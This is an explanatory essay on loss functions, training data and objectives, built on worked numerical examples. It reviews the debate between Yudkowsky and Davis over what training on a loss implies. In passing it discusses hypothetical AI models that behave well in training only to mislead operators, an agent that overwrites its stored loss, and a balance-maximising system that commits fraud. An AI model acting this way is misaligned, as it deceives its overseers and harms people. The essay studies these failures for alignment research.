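# What a loss function means without its training data, and how loss, data and training together determine what a model optimises

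## The parts of a training run and the question in dispute

A loss function is a rule that takes one prediction and one correct answer and returns a number, which is larger when the prediction is worse. To train a model, machine learning engineers adjust the numbers inside a program, called its parameters, until its predictions on a collection of examples, the training data, have a low loss. Campolo (2025), in *Loss*, a history of error in statistics and computing, traces the statistical sense of the word to 1939 and the statistician Abraham Wald, who had industrial production in mind and counted the cost of an error in money. Neural networks, the kind of model behind image recognisers and chatbots, learn by reducing a loss. People who try to predict how such systems will behave, and whether advanced ones will be dangerous, therefore often reason from the loss function. They disagree about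 whether they can do so without first specifying the training data.

### The rule, the data and the average

Google's *Linear regression*, a page of an introductory course, describes a model that predicts a car's fuel economy from its weight. The model predicts 23.1 miles per gallon for a 2,370-pound car that actually gets 24, so it is off by 0.9. The loss is 0.9 under *absolute error*, which is the size of the miss, and 0.81 under *squared error*, which is the miss multiplied by itself. A miss of 3 would give a loss of 3 under absolute error and 9 under squared error. Grabocka (2017), in a set of lecture slides titled *Deep Learning*, writes the type of a loss function as L(y, ŷ): R × R → R. The function takes two real numbers, the answer and the prediction, and returns one, without taking a dataset as an argument.

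Training needs two more ingredients. One is the dataset D, a list of N pairs (xₙ, yₙ), each an input with its correct answer. The other is a family of functions, written f_θ, with one member for every setting of the parameters θ. For straight lines the family is f_θ(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x, and θ is two numbers, the intercept and the slope. For a neural network the architecture (how many units, wired together in what way) determines the family, and θ may run to billions of numbers. With ℓ for the loss function, the *training objective* is the average loss over the dataset:

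L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(xₙ), yₙ)

Engineers often add a penalty for large parameters to the training objective, whatever the data are. This penalty is not part of the loss function in the sense above, because it doesn't compare predictions with answers.

The examples in D are normally a sample from some larger source, such as all the cars on the road or all the text people write. Averaging the loss over that whole source, instead of over the sample, gives the *population objective*. Statisticians call this the expected risk, and they call the training objective the empirical risk. Engineers usually care about the population objective, but nobody can compute it without knowing the distribution the data came from. *Loss and risk*, a university course handout by Fleuret, explains that the training average is an unbiased estimate of the population average for a function chosen without looking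 at the data. Training breaks that condition because it picks a function for scoring well on those examples, and Fleuret warns that there is no simple bound for a function picked this way.

EPFL's *Supervised learning as loss minimization*, another course page, illustrates the gap with a small example. A random generator produced three points, (0, −1), (2, 4) and (2, 3), by adding noise to the line y = 2x − 1. The line with the lowest average squared error on those points is y = 2.25x − 1, which scores 0.167, while the generator's own line scores 0.333. Over the whole distribution, however, the generator's line has the lower average squared error. The noise adds the same amount to both lines' error, but the fitted line is also off by 0.25x, which adds 0.0625 when x follows a standard normal distribution, as it does in EPFL's generator.

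### Filling in the data

The average is a function L(ℓ, D, θ) of the loss ℓ, the dataset D and the parameters θ. Fixing the loss and the dataset leaves a function of θ alone. Programmers loosely call this *currying*. Strictly, currying means rewriting a function of several arguments so that it takes them one at a time, and supplying the first few to get a function of the rest is called partial application. The word entered the dispute through the comments on Davis's *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, a forum post about neural networks as curve-fitting. One commenter described a loss function "curried with the training data", and a later comment shortened this to "the curried loss". Both phrases mean the training objective.

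Working code does the same thing without the vocabulary. JAX's *Automatic differentiation*, the tutorial for a widely used numerical library, sets up four examples with three input numbers and a true-or-false label each, and then defines a function named `loss` whose only arguments are the weights `W` and the offset `b`. The function looks up the four examples by name, in variables defined above it, so whoever calls it supplies only parameters. For one random choice of parameters it returns 2.97, slightly worse than the 2.77 that a model would score by giving every label even odds. Flip one of the four labels and the same `W` and `b` will in general produce a different number, though the scoring rule has not changed at all. (The function adds up the four losses instead of averaging them. Dividing by a fixed N does not move the minimum.)

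The variable named `loss` in that tutorial is thus the training objective, and other sources use the word the same way. Bunse's *Deep Learning*, a lecture for physicists, gives as a "typical loss" an expression L_D(β), the sum of squared errors over the training set, with the dataset reduced to a subscript and the parameters β as the only argument. A tutorial for PyTorch, another such library, uses both senses in one sentence, describing the loss function as a measure of how far a result is from its target and as the thing to minimise in training. Fleuret states on the last slide of his handout that practitioners call both objects "loss". Some authors reserve *cost function* for the average, but too few do so for readers to rely on the distinction.

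Using "loss function" for both the rule and its average over a dataset does little harm in a lecture, where the dataset has just been described. It matters more in general claims about what "the loss function" does to a model, because a claim can be true of the average over a particular dataset but be false or have no clear meaning when applied to the rule alone.

### Three points, two losses

An example small enough to work by hand shows how much the result depends on the data. The task is to find the straight line with the lowest average loss on the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 5).

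On any straight line, the height at x = 1 is halfway between the heights at x = 0 and x = 2. If e₀, e₁ and e₂ are a line's errors (answer minus prediction) at these three points, the predictions therefore cancel in e₀ − 2e₁ + e₂, leaving only the answers. So every line satisfies e₀ − 2e₁ + e₂ = 0 − 2·1 + 5 = 3. The two losses differ in which combination of errors satisfying this equation gives the lowest loss.

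The total absolute error is lowest when the whole error is on the middle point, where each unit counts double towards the 3. So e₁ = −1.5, the other two errors are zero, and the line y = 2.5x runs through the outer points. Squared error penalises large errors disproportionately, so the best fit spreads the error over all three points. The sum of squares is lowest when the errors are in the same proportion as the coefficients 1, −2 and 1. The errors are then 0.5, −1 and 0.5, and the line is y = 2.5x − 0.5.

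If the last point moves from (2, 5) to (2, 2), the combination becomes 0 − 2 + 2 = 0. A line can then pass through every point, and y = x minimises both losses.

| Line | Squared error, last point (2, 5) | Absolute error, last point (2, 5) | Squared error, last point (2, 2) | Absolute error, last point (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2.5x − 0.5 | **0.50** | 0.67 | 2.50 | 1.33 |
| y = 2.5x | 0.75 | **0.50** | 3.75 | 1.50 |
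| y = x | 3.00 | 1.00 | **0.00** | **0.00** |

Each column of the table is one training objective, a loss and a dataset that together assign a number to every line. The table shows only three lines from the family, but the bold figures are the lowest that any straight line can reach. The same loss with different data selects a different line. Two losses with the same data may select different lines, as on the left, or the same line, as on the right. Squared error alone does not select a line, because any line becomes the minimiser, under both squared and absolute error, when three data points are placed on it.

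Even the usual advice on choosing between squared error and absolute error depends on the data. Google teaches that squared error pulls a line towards outliers, while absolute error leaves it nearer the bulk of the points. Given the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 5), most people would probably call the last one the outlier, yet the absolute-error line goes straight through it and the squared-error line misses it by half a unit. The advice assumes that the outlier lies outside a bulk of other points, and three points are too few to form one.

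### Gradient descent

Engineers train neural networks by *gradient descent* because they can't solve directly for the minimum of the training objective, as they can when fitting a straight line. They compute how steeply the objective rises or falls with each parameter, change all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it fastest, and repeat.

Training on the original three points with squared error can start from θ₀ = 0 and θ₁ = 0, a line that predicts 0 everywhere. The training objective is then (0 + 1 + 25)/3, or about 8.67. Its derivative is −4 with respect to the intercept θ₀ and about −7.33 with respect to the slope θ₁, so both parameters should increase. Raising them by one tenth of those amounts gives θ₀ = 0.4 and θ₁ = 0.73, and the objective falls to 3.33. Repeated steps bring the parameters arbitrarily close to −0.5 and 2.5. If the last point is (2, 2) instead, the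 same loss and starting line give derivatives of −2 and −3.33, and the steps lead to y = x. The data affect every step because each step uses the derivative of the training objective.

Gradient descent needs a loss function that changes smoothly enough with small changes in the parameters to give a usable slope. The most natural score for a classifier, 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, doesn't work because a slightly better classifier usually gets the same labels right, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Engineers therefore train classifiers on a smoother substitute, usually one that scores the probability the model gives to the correct label.

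Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use that substitute too. The input is a stretch of text, cut into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and the correct answer is the token that came next. The model predicts a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one, −log p(next token). With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Fleuret lists the general form, −log q(z), as the standard loss for density estimation, the task of learning how probable different data are. Every position in a document supplies one example, so a page of text yields hundreds of input–answer pairs without anyone labelling them. The training objective is the average loss over all positions in all the documents. Nothing in the formula is specific to language,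 so the same loss would train a predictor of moves on chess games in notation, or a predictor of bases on strings of DNA letters.

### The question, in three parts

What does a loss function imply about the behaviour of a model trained on it? This combines several questions that can have different answers.

The first question is what the loss alone fixes, whatever the dataset. The three points show that it does not fix a particular function. They leave open whether it fixes something more general, such as how a model trades one large error against several small ones.

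The loss and the data together determine the training objective, which gives every member of the family a score. How much the objective determines about a model's behaviour depends on how many members share the best score, and on whether a good score on the examples is any evidence of how the model behaves on other inputs.

The training process determines the rest, as the same three points show if the family is enlarged to include cubic curves. Curves of the form y = 1.5x² − 0.5x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) pass exactly through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 5) for every value of c, because the last term is zero at all three inputs. Squared and absolute error are therefore both zero for all of these curves. At x = 3 they predict 12 + 6c, which can be any number. Gradient descent will still end at a particular c, which depends on the parameters' starting values and on how the steps changed them.

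## The argument over whether a loss function implies anything by itself

The argument started with item 16 of *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the list, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gave his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as broadly capable as people, to kill everyone. He wrote in item 16 that training hard on an exact loss function does not create "an explicit internal representation of the loss function inside an AI" which the AI then keeps pursuing in environments unlike the ones it trained in. In March 2024 Zack M. Davis, a programmer, replied in his post on neural networks as curve-fitting. He argued that it makes no sense to ask what a loss function implies without naming the data. If he is right, item 16 is not so much false as incomplete, because it doesn't specify the training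 data.

### What Yudkowsky was arguing against

Yudkowsky opens that part of the list by mocking a reader who treats machine learning as a genie and the loss function as the wording of a wish. This reader proposes to get a well-behaved AGI by training a huge network on a dataset of agents doing nice things and adding computing power. Yudkowsky thinks item 16 alone defeats any proposal like this, which assumes that optimising a loss calculated from some simple concept produces an AI that has adopted the concept as its goal.

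Alignment researchers call a training objective *outer-aligned* if it matches what the designers want, and a model *inner-aligned* if it pursues that objective, though they dispute the exact definitions. In these terms, the claim in item 16 is that training hard on a well-chosen objective does not by itself make a model inner-aligned.

Yudkowsky's evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of an organism's genes that reach later generations, including copies carried by its relatives. Selection applied this one criterion to human ancestors throughout their history, yet people do not set out to maximise it, and they invented contraception. He calls human evolution the only known case of an outer optimisation process producing general intelligence, and expects gradient descent to repeat the pattern.

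Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objects that evolution is neither the only analogy for training a neural network nor the best one. Every human brain has circuitry that delivers reward, and people grow up valuing many things other than the firing of that circuitry. Turner argues that this learning, which happens through small local updates within one lifetime, resembles neural network training more closely than natural selection does. His objection weakens the analogy with evolution, but it doesn't support the view that a trained model will pursue its loss function literally, because on his account billions of people have failed to become inner-aligned with their own reward systems.

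Other items in MIRI's list explain why Yudkowsky doubts that more training would close the gap. A loss function scores outputs, so two systems with the same outputs in training receive the same loss, even if one of them behaves well only to mislead its operators. A mistaken belief leads to wrong predictions, which raise the loss, so gradient descent corrects it, but a mistaken goal that produces the right output on every training case does not raise the loss. Yudkowsky also thinks the training cases cannot include the ones that worry him most, because the operators would not survive collecting them.

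*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) disputes a more basic assumption, that trained models satisfy their stated objective. It argues that three familiar kinds of error prevent this in every realistic setting. The family of functions may not contain the ideal one (approximation error), training uses a finite sample instead of the whole distribution (estimation error), and training stops short of the minimum (optimisation error). Item 16 would still apply if engineers could remove all three, because a model could have the lowest possible loss without containing anything that aims at low loss.

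### Davis's reply

Davis agrees with the literal statement in item 16. He does not think that fitting a function by gradient descent puts an explicit representation of the loss inside the function. He asks why anyone would want one there, and what that would even mean. These questions rest on several claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

He begins with a straight line fitted by squared error. The line contains no representation of squared-error minimisation. The least-squares line through the three points of the earlier example, y = 2.5x − 0.5, consists of two numbers, and neither of them scores anything. Squared error mattered while someone was choosing the line and has no role in it afterwards. Davis thinks the same is true of neural networks, which he describes as piecewise-linear functions, or straight pieces joined at corners. (A commenter pointed out that transformers,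 the networks behind language models, are not piecewise linear. The comparison with the line doesn't depend on it.)

Davis then writes that "the model is the dataset", which is too strong if taken literally. The cubic curves in the earlier example all pass through the same three points but differ everywhere else, so the points alone do not determine the curve. Davis himself attributes the success of very large networks on new inputs to the simpler functions that a larger family contains, and the size of the family is not a property of the examples. Experiments are needed to show how closely the claim holds for real networks.

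The argument is about his claim about meaning. He asks, "Mean squared error of what?" and tells the reader to finish the sentence. Yet a few lines earlier he says that the loss function defines how the choice of line responds to the data, and that squared error is more sensitive to outliers than absolute error. Both remarks describe what a loss function does without naming a dataset. A narrower claim fits the rest of his post better, namely that a loss function does not imply any particular behaviour in the fitted model until someone supplies the data.

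### Approximating the wrong function

Davis traces the confusion he sees to a theory about where the danger lies, in which training a model produces an intelligent agent inside it. The agent has a *utility function*, a score for outcomes that it tries to maximise. People who expect this tend to see training as an attempt to copy the loss function into the agent's utility function, and a bad copy as the danger. Davis says he can't rule out inner agents, but he thinks it more likely that someone will deliberately build an agent that uses neural networks as parts.

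His model for this is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which combines two networks with a search that engineers wrote. One network maps a board position to probabilities for the next move. The other maps a position to the expected result, from +1 for a certain win to −1 for a certain loss. The search uses both networks to decide which continuations to explore. Training then moves the first network towards the moves the search preferred. It moves the second towards the actual result of the game, with squared error as the loss function.

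Davis imagines a similarly superhuman system that acts in the real world and keeps improving a function that maps actions to the balance of a certain bank account. If the search finds that fraud increases the balance, an accurate function will give fraud a high value, and the system will commit more of it. The network has generalised exactly as its builders would expect. The builders could have left examples of fraud out of the data if anyone had been checking for it, but in this example the system checks only the balance.

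The bank account example is good support for what Davis says about data. Squared error could score the predictions of both the Go player and the embezzler. The systems differ in their correct answers, which are game results for the Go player and account balances for the embezzler, so nobody could find the fault by studying the loss function.

The example may not conflict with Yudkowsky's view. Items 18 and 19 of MIRI's list describe much the same failure: a signal such as human approval or a webcam image does not reliably measure whether things are going well, and a powerful system that optimises the signal will find ways to raise it that its builders would hate. Yudkowsky adds this danger to the inner one, while Davis considers it the better default guess.

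The choice affects what a safety team should examine. For a deliberately built agent, the team can ask which quantity the networks estimate and how strongly the search optimises it. If an agent may form inside a network, inspecting the data and the surrounding code is not enough. Davis allows that, even in his version, careful designs may lose out to systems that search harder.

### Whether the two men mean the same thing by "loss function"

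The commenter who introduced the word "curried" to the dispute saw no confusion and took Yudkowsky's "loss function" to mean the training objective.

The wording of MIRI's list supports the commenter. The proposal that Yudkowsky mocks specifies a dataset. Item 16 concerns a loss "calculated using some simple concept", and a concept such as niceness enters that calculation through the answers in the data, not through a formula such as squared error. Genetic fitness, his example of an exact and simple loss function, is also closer to a training objective than to a bare scoring rule, since the traits that increase fitness depend on the environment. Others in the field speak the same way. A commenter on a post by Turner remarked that people who hope for an "aligned loss function" are thinking about the labels rather than about replacing one formula with another.

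Specifying the training data also answers Davis's question about why anyone would want the loss represented inside the model. Suppose the data contain many outcomes that people have rated good or bad. The commenter who proposed the reconciliation noted that a model that represents the resulting objective has to represent something about the difference between good and bad outcomes, which seems worth having. A model that represents only squared error has learned nothing about that difference.

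Davis thinks that someone who had read the textbooks he had would not write something like item 16, but teaching materials use "loss" in both senses. Kautz, in *Machine Learning is Calculus Plus Linear Algebra*, defines the loss of a candidate function as the errors it makes on the training data, so one of his students might find nothing odd in item 16.

Yudkowsky had himself described this kind of confusion sixteen years before Davis's post, in *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (2008), which discusses words that need two things filled in but look as if they need only one. "Attractive", for example, depends on the admirer as well as the admired. By the standard of Bloogah, a fictional alien, a certain woman scores 0.01 and a slime mould scores 3, while by another standard the same woman scores 5. Yudkowsky's remedy is to give each standard its own name, so that all observers can agree on every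 score. "Loss" needs the same treatment, because it depends on the dataset just as "attractive" depends on the admirer.

If Yudkowsky means the training objective, the complaint that his sentence has no definite meaning fails. But Davis's point about the line still holds, because a line does not contain its training objective either. The line y = 2.5x − 0.5 passes exactly through (0, −0.5), (1, 2) and (2, 4.5), so it minimises both squared and absolute error on those points. It also minimises squared error on (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 5). Someone who has only the line therefore cannot tell which points or which loss produced it.

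Another comment objected that the reconciliation leaves out new situations, the main concern of item 16. The commenter preferred to treat the loss and the data together as an environment in which the learned function acts. A function could do as well as possible in that environment without searching for low loss, and the environment gives little information about situations it doesn't contain. This explains Yudkowsky's worry better than a difference in vocabulary does. It also shifts the argument from what the loss means to what a fitted function does on inputs missing from its training data.

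### Whether "just a function" excludes anything

The most hostile reply accused Davis of a familiar fallacy. One can call a tiger just a set of atoms, or a program just a list of bits, without learning whether the tiger bites. The commenter offered a parody of the argument. With a suitable encoding, any AGI is a position in the decimal expansion of pi, a position is an ordinary number, ordinary numbers are harmless, and so AGI is harmless. (The parody assumes that every finite string of digits occurs somewhere in pi, which mathematicians believe but have not proved.)

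The same commenter rejected the example of the line, because a point or a line in a suitable space could represent an optimisation algorithm. The commenter thought it likely that large language models already contain something of the sort. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the leading models at the time, could write working code for many error-minimising procedures, so the commenter reasoned that something inside them must correspond to those procedures. Another reader suggested replacing "neural network" with Davis's phrase for it throughout the standard arguments for expecting goal-directed AI. If the arguments are just as convincing after the change, then using the phrase does not refute them.

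Davis had conceded the general point in the post, writing that functions are so general a category that he could never rule out a function approximator implementing an agent. He answered the accusation by saying that he had written for other readers. Many people on the forum speculate about the future of AI without having read a textbook on it, he said, and do not know that the people who wrote the standard ones, such as Simon Prince and Christopher Bishop, do not think of themselves as writing about agents.

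The objection is right that "it is not an optimiser" does not follow from "it is a function". It also gives a meaning to the phrase that Davis found empty. A network would represent squared-error minimisation if some part of it generated candidate answers, scored them by squared error and kept the best. But the evidence from code-writing does not show that any network does this with its own training objective. A model that can write a least-squares routine has information about least squares, just as it has about bridge-building. Knowing about a procedure is different from pursuing its goal, and Item 16 is about what a system pursues.

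### How the function computes its outputs

Davis quotes Jack Gallagher, an engineer, who compared the debate to discussing crash tests with people who insist that a car's wheels must be made of little cars, since otherwise they could not move forward. One commenter replied that the analogy fails because describing a network as a function tells us which output goes with which input but leaves out the process that produces the output. With limited computing resources, some processes can do a job that others can't. In chess, for example, it helps to look ahead at possible moves and replies. Training searches for a process that gives accurate outputs, so a search for good chess programs may well find programs that themselves search.

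Two processes that fit the same data can still behave differently, because the data cover only some of the possible inputs. A table of good replies to ten thousand chess positions and a program that looks ahead could agree on all ten thousand and differ on the next one. Someone who knows which of the two the network contains can predict that difference, which can't be done from the fit to the data alone.

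Another commenter pressed the point by asking which functions are easy for networks to learn. One example was a rule that looks at a few fixed positions in a string of zeros and ones and gives 1 if an odd number of them hold a 1, and 0 otherwise. If the positions are the first, third and ninth, the string 101000001 has three ones there, so the answer is 1. A tiny circuit can compute this rule. But when a small share of the answers in the data are wrong, learning it from examples is thought to take an amount of computation that grows very rapidly with the number of relevant positions. By contrast, specialists struggled for decades to predict how proteins fold, and then neural networks learned to do it. The commenter asked by what measure the first problem is complicated and the second simple. Davis answered tentatively that a small circuit can still be hard to find among a vast number of others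 that would fit the same evidence, and that "what a simple function" is perhaps not the right reaction to it.

The exchange exposes a weakness in the function-approximation view. It does not explain which approximations training will reach, so it gives little basis for predicting how a model will behave on new inputs. Statistics alone would not supply the missing explanation. Windows on Theory's *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* grants that much of the vocabulary of machine learning renames older statistical ideas, but argues that a purely statistical view misses crucial aspects of why deep learning works.

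Davis later reviewed his own post and restated its purpose more plainly. He thought the forum's readers came away picturing deep learning as breeding an animal to do one's bidding, which is frightening because nobody controls evolution. He did not get this picture from Prince's textbook, which he describes as a book of computational statistics. He said that he was not calling AI harmless because it is mathematics, and that mathematics can obviously kill people. He advised thinking about how a model's outputs interpolate its training data, instead of about a little animal that fails to adopt the utility function its trainers had in mind. This advice about mental pictures is much easier to defend than the claim about meaning, but it offers little guidance for inputs that do not lie between the training examples.

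### Four uses of "loss"

Turner distinguishes four things that people mean by the word.

*Physical loss* is the computation the hardware runs during training to produce the numbers that update the network. *Mathematical loss* is the idealised function that people prove theorems about. Turner's example pairs a scoring rule with a dataset of handwritten digits, so this sense covers both the rule alone and the rule with its data. In the third usage, a loss function *represents a goal*, as when someone wants a loss "aligned with" writing good novels. In the fourth, an agent *cares about* achieving a low loss.

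Sorting the phrases from the dispute in this way shows how far apart the two sides were.

| Phrase | Use of "loss" | Are the data filled in? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: training hard on an exact loss function | Mathematical | Yes |
| Yudkowsky: an AI that goes on pursuing the loss function | Something an agent cares about | Yes |
| Yudkowsky: operators whom an AI could deceive or replace to change its score | Physical | Yes, by live human ratings |
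| The reader whom Yudkowsky mocks: the loss function as a wish | Representation of a goal | Yes, by examples of nice behaviour |
| Davis: a line contains no general squared-error minimisation | Mathematical | No |

Yudkowsky moves among all four uses within a few items. In item 16 he deliberately shifts from the mathematical use to the caring use in one sentence, because he is denying that the first produces the second. Davis keeps to one use, which leaves out the data, and reads item 16 as if Yudkowsky kept to it too.

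Turner would keep the physical and mathematical uses and drop the idea that a loss represents a goal. Calling a loss aligned with writing good novels might mean that a system can get a low loss only by writing one, that only the text of good novels reaches the minimum in some idealised version of the problem, or that training on the loss produces a model that writes good novels when prompted. One of these can be true when another is false, and only the last describes the resulting model. Turner regards a loss function as a source of updates to a network, and compares reward to a chisel, which shapes a thing without resembling it. He therefore considers it a type error to ask whether the loss captures what people want.

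Some of Turner's readers defended a modest version of the usage. One argued that it is worth asking whether bad behaviour would receive a high loss, because gradient descent tends to correct behaviour that does, given enough time. Turner could accept this question, since it doesn't require the loss to represent anything. In reply to a similar comment, he suggested saying directly that training rewarded a bad action in a particular situation, which identifies what went wrong and where.

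Saying that an agent cares about loss can also mean two things. The agent might care about the number the computer stores in memory as the loss, or it might care about its predictions matching the correct answers, weighing one error against another as the loss function does. Only the first kind of agent would have a reason to overwrite the memory. According to Item 16, training does not reliably produce either kind, but showing that a model doesn't care about the stored number would not settle whether it cares about being right.

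## What the loss function fixes without data, and where it can be exchanged for data

In *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, Davis asks, "Mean squared error of what?" Part of the answer doesn't depend on the dataset. For any spread of correct answers at an input, the mean is the prediction with the lowest average squared error, and the median is the prediction with the lowest average absolute error. Every loss function fixes a rule of this kind for turning a spread of answers into one prediction, whatever the dataset.

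### Four answers at one input

Suppose an input occurs four times in the data, with the answers 0, 0, 0 and 10. They might be the numbers of spare parts that a workshop needed on four days that looked alike beforehand. A model that sees only the input has to make the same prediction all four times, so it can't be right every time. The loss function determines which compromise is best. If P is the distribution of answers at the input, the best prediction is

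T(P) = argmin over a of E[ℓ(a, y)], with y drawn from P

where "argmin over a" means the value of a that makes the expected loss smallest.

If the answers are 0, 0, 0 and 10, the best single prediction under squared error is 2.5, where the three overshoots of 2.5 balance the one undershoot of 7.5. Under absolute error it is 0, because raising the prediction by one unit moves it closer to one answer and further from the other three.

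The *90% quantile loss* is 0.9 for each unit by which a prediction is too low and 0.1 for each unit by which it is too high, which would suit a workshop that especially wants to avoid running out of parts. Raising the prediction by one unit now reduces the loss by 0.9 on one day and increases it by 0.1 on each of the other three, so the total loss keeps falling until the prediction reaches 10.

| Prediction | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Average 90% quantile loss |
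|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | **2.5** | 2.25 |
| 2.5 | **18.75** | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 10 | 75 | 7.5 | **0.75** |

Log loss, which is used to train language models, applies to a different kind of prediction, in which the model gives a probability to each possible answer. The average loss is lowest when those probabilities match the actual proportions, 3/4 for 0 and 1/4 for 10. That forecast scores 0.56, against 0.69 for even odds. The other three best predictions can be calculated from these probabilities, but the probabilities cannot be recovered from 2.5 alone.

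The same rule applies to whole functions. If the family can set the prediction at each input separately, minimising the population objective splits into one problem per input. The best function is then f(x) = T(Pₓ), where Pₓ is the distribution of answers at input x. The loss function determines T, and the data source determines every Pₓ. A language model that reached this minimum would assign each possible next token a probability equal to the frequency with which it follows the preceding text.

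### What a loss can single out

Statisticians developed this theory to judge human and mechanical forecasters. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how badly evaluation goes wrong when the loss doesn't match the forecast. He simulated a volatile asset price and three people predicting it a day ahead. The statistician knows the process that generates the prices and always predicts the true mean. The optimist always predicts 5, and the pessimist always predicts 0.05.

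Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician wins easily on squared error, scoring 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist wins narrowly on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and by a factor of about 18 on absolute percentage error, which divides each miss by the actual price. The simulated prices are usually small and occasionally large, so their median is less than half their mean. The statistician predicts the mean, which is the wrong summary for absolute error and absolute percentage error. A forecaster who knows the same process, and knows that forecasts will be judged on absolute error, predicts the median and scores 0.86.

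Gneiting calls a property of a distribution *elicitable* if it is the only best prediction under some loss function. Means and quantiles are elicitable, so regression can estimate them. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) likewise describes an elicitable property as the solution to an optimisation problem.

Other properties are not elicitable. Gneiting proves this for *conditional value-at-risk*, a popular measure in finance that averages the outcomes in the worst tail of a distribution. He uses a necessary condition from earlier work by Kent Osband: if two distributions share a value of an elicitable property, any mixture of them must share it too. The variance doesn't meet this condition, because an answer that is always 0 and an answer that is always 10 both have zero variance, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 25. So no loss that scores a single number can have the variance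 as its best prediction for every distribution.

Extra data can overcome this obstacle. An engineer can fit one model to the answers and another to their squares, both with squared error, and subtract the square of the first model's prediction from the second model's prediction. For the workshop, this gives a variance of 25 − 6.25 = 18.75.

Statisticians call a loss for probability forecasts *proper* if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true distribution. Log loss is proper, and so is the squared error of the probabilities. Proper losses were originally meant to reward honesty, since a forecaster scored with one expects to do best by reporting what she believes. A trained model that minimises a proper loss in expectation has *calibrated* probabilities, so that, for example, 30% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 30% turn out positive.

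### When the choice of loss stops mattering

If all four answers had been 10, the best prediction would be 10 under squared error, absolute error and the quantile loss, and log loss would be lowest when 10 was given a probability of 1. When each input has one certain answer and some function in the family gives the right answer for every input, that function minimises every loss that is lowest for a correct prediction. The choice among such losses matters only if something prevents a perfect fit. In the workshop, the conflicting answers prevent it. In the earlier example with the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 5), each input had a single answer, but no straight line could pass through all three points.

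This condition is common in training sets even where it is rare in the world. A photograph usually occurs once in a dataset, with one label, so a large enough network can fit that label exactly even if experts would disagree about it. The losses may then share a minimiser for the training objective but not for the population objective.

Two losses can also have the same best prediction when the answers conflict. Squared and absolute error do if the answers are distributed symmetrically around a single peak, because the mean and the median then coincide. Gneiting cites a result by Clive Granger that extends this, under suitable conditions, to losses that depend only on the size of the error.

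A larger class of losses agrees with squared error on every distribution. Take any function φ whose graph curves upwards, and define

ℓ(a, y) = φ(y) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(y − a)

This is a *Bregman loss*. It is the height of the graph of φ at y above the tangent line at a. With φ(y) = y², it is the squared error, (y − a)². With φ(y) = y⁴, it is y⁴ + 3a⁴ − 4a³y, which penalises the same error more heavily when y and a are large.

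All Bregman losses have the mean as their best prediction. If m is the mean of the answers, taking expectations and subtracting gives

E[ℓ(a, y)] − E[ℓ(m, y)] = φ(m) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(m − a) = ℓ(a, m)

and the right-hand side is never negative, because the tangent to an upward curve never lies above it. The converse, which Gneiting credits to Leonard Savage in 1971, is that under mild smoothness conditions no other losses have this property. The fourth power of the error, (y − a)⁴, looks like a close relative of squared error but isn't a Bregman loss, and its best prediction for the workshop is about 4.1 instead of 2.5.

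When a yes-or-no label is coded as 1 or 0, its mean is the probability of a yes. Log loss on such labels is a Bregman loss, so the same function minimises the population objective under log loss and squared error. Switching between the two may still change how well training goes.

The agreement holds only if the model family can match the mean at every input. Fitting the line y = θx to the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 5) with squared error gives a slope of 2.2. Using the Bregman loss built from φ(y) = y log y, which engineers use for counts, gives a slope of 2. At any single input, each loss is lowest at the mean, but the line cannot match the mean at all three inputs, and the two losses weigh the remaining errors differently.

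### How much of Davis's claim survives

Davis's claim about meaning is too strong as worded, because T is fixed before anyone collects an example. Someone who knows only that a model minimises squared error over a rich family can predict that its errors at each input will average out to zero. If the loss is log loss, they can predict calibrated probabilities. These predictions about behaviour are conditional. They specify how the function responds to the answers, as Davis wrote about his fitted line, but not what the answers will be.

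The choice of loss function can still determine what a system does. Suppose that for Davis's bank-balance machine, fraud brings in 10 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, while honest work always brings in 1. A network trained with squared error estimates the mean, which is 2.5 for fraud and 1 for work, so the machine commits fraud. If the network is trained on the same records with absolute error, it estimates the median, which is 0 for fraud, so the machine works. This is not a reliable safety measure, because fraud that succeeded three times in four would have a median of 10. But the loss function determines how rare a windfall can be before the machine stops pursuing it, and that part of the machine's behaviour can be read from the formula.

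### Moving weight from the loss into the data

Engineers often make some examples count more than others by multiplying their losses by a weight. A missed tumour might count fifty times as much as a false alarm. They can get the same objective without touching the loss, by changing how often each example appears. With w(y) for the weight on answer y and W for the average weight, Σ P(y)w(y), the argument takes two lines:

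Σ P(y) · w(y) · ℓ(a, y) = W · Σ P′(y) · ℓ(a, y), where P′(y) = w(y)P(y)/W

W does not depend on the prediction a, so both sums have the same minimiser.

P′ is the distribution an engineer would get by sampling each answer in proportion to its weight. In a finite dataset, giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. If the workshop triples the weight on the day that needed ten parts, the data are effectively 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10. The best prediction under squared error becomes 5, and the best prediction under log loss gives 0 and 10 equal probability. The same argument holds if the weights also depend on the input.

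*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), connects both methods to research on cost-sensitive learning, which deals with classifiers whose mistakes are not equally serious. That research includes papers by Charles Elkan in 2001 and by Bianca Zadrozny and others in 2003. The NBER paper also names the practical drawbacks of resampling. Dropping examples wastes data, repeating them wastes computation, and drawing them at random matches the intended weights only on average.

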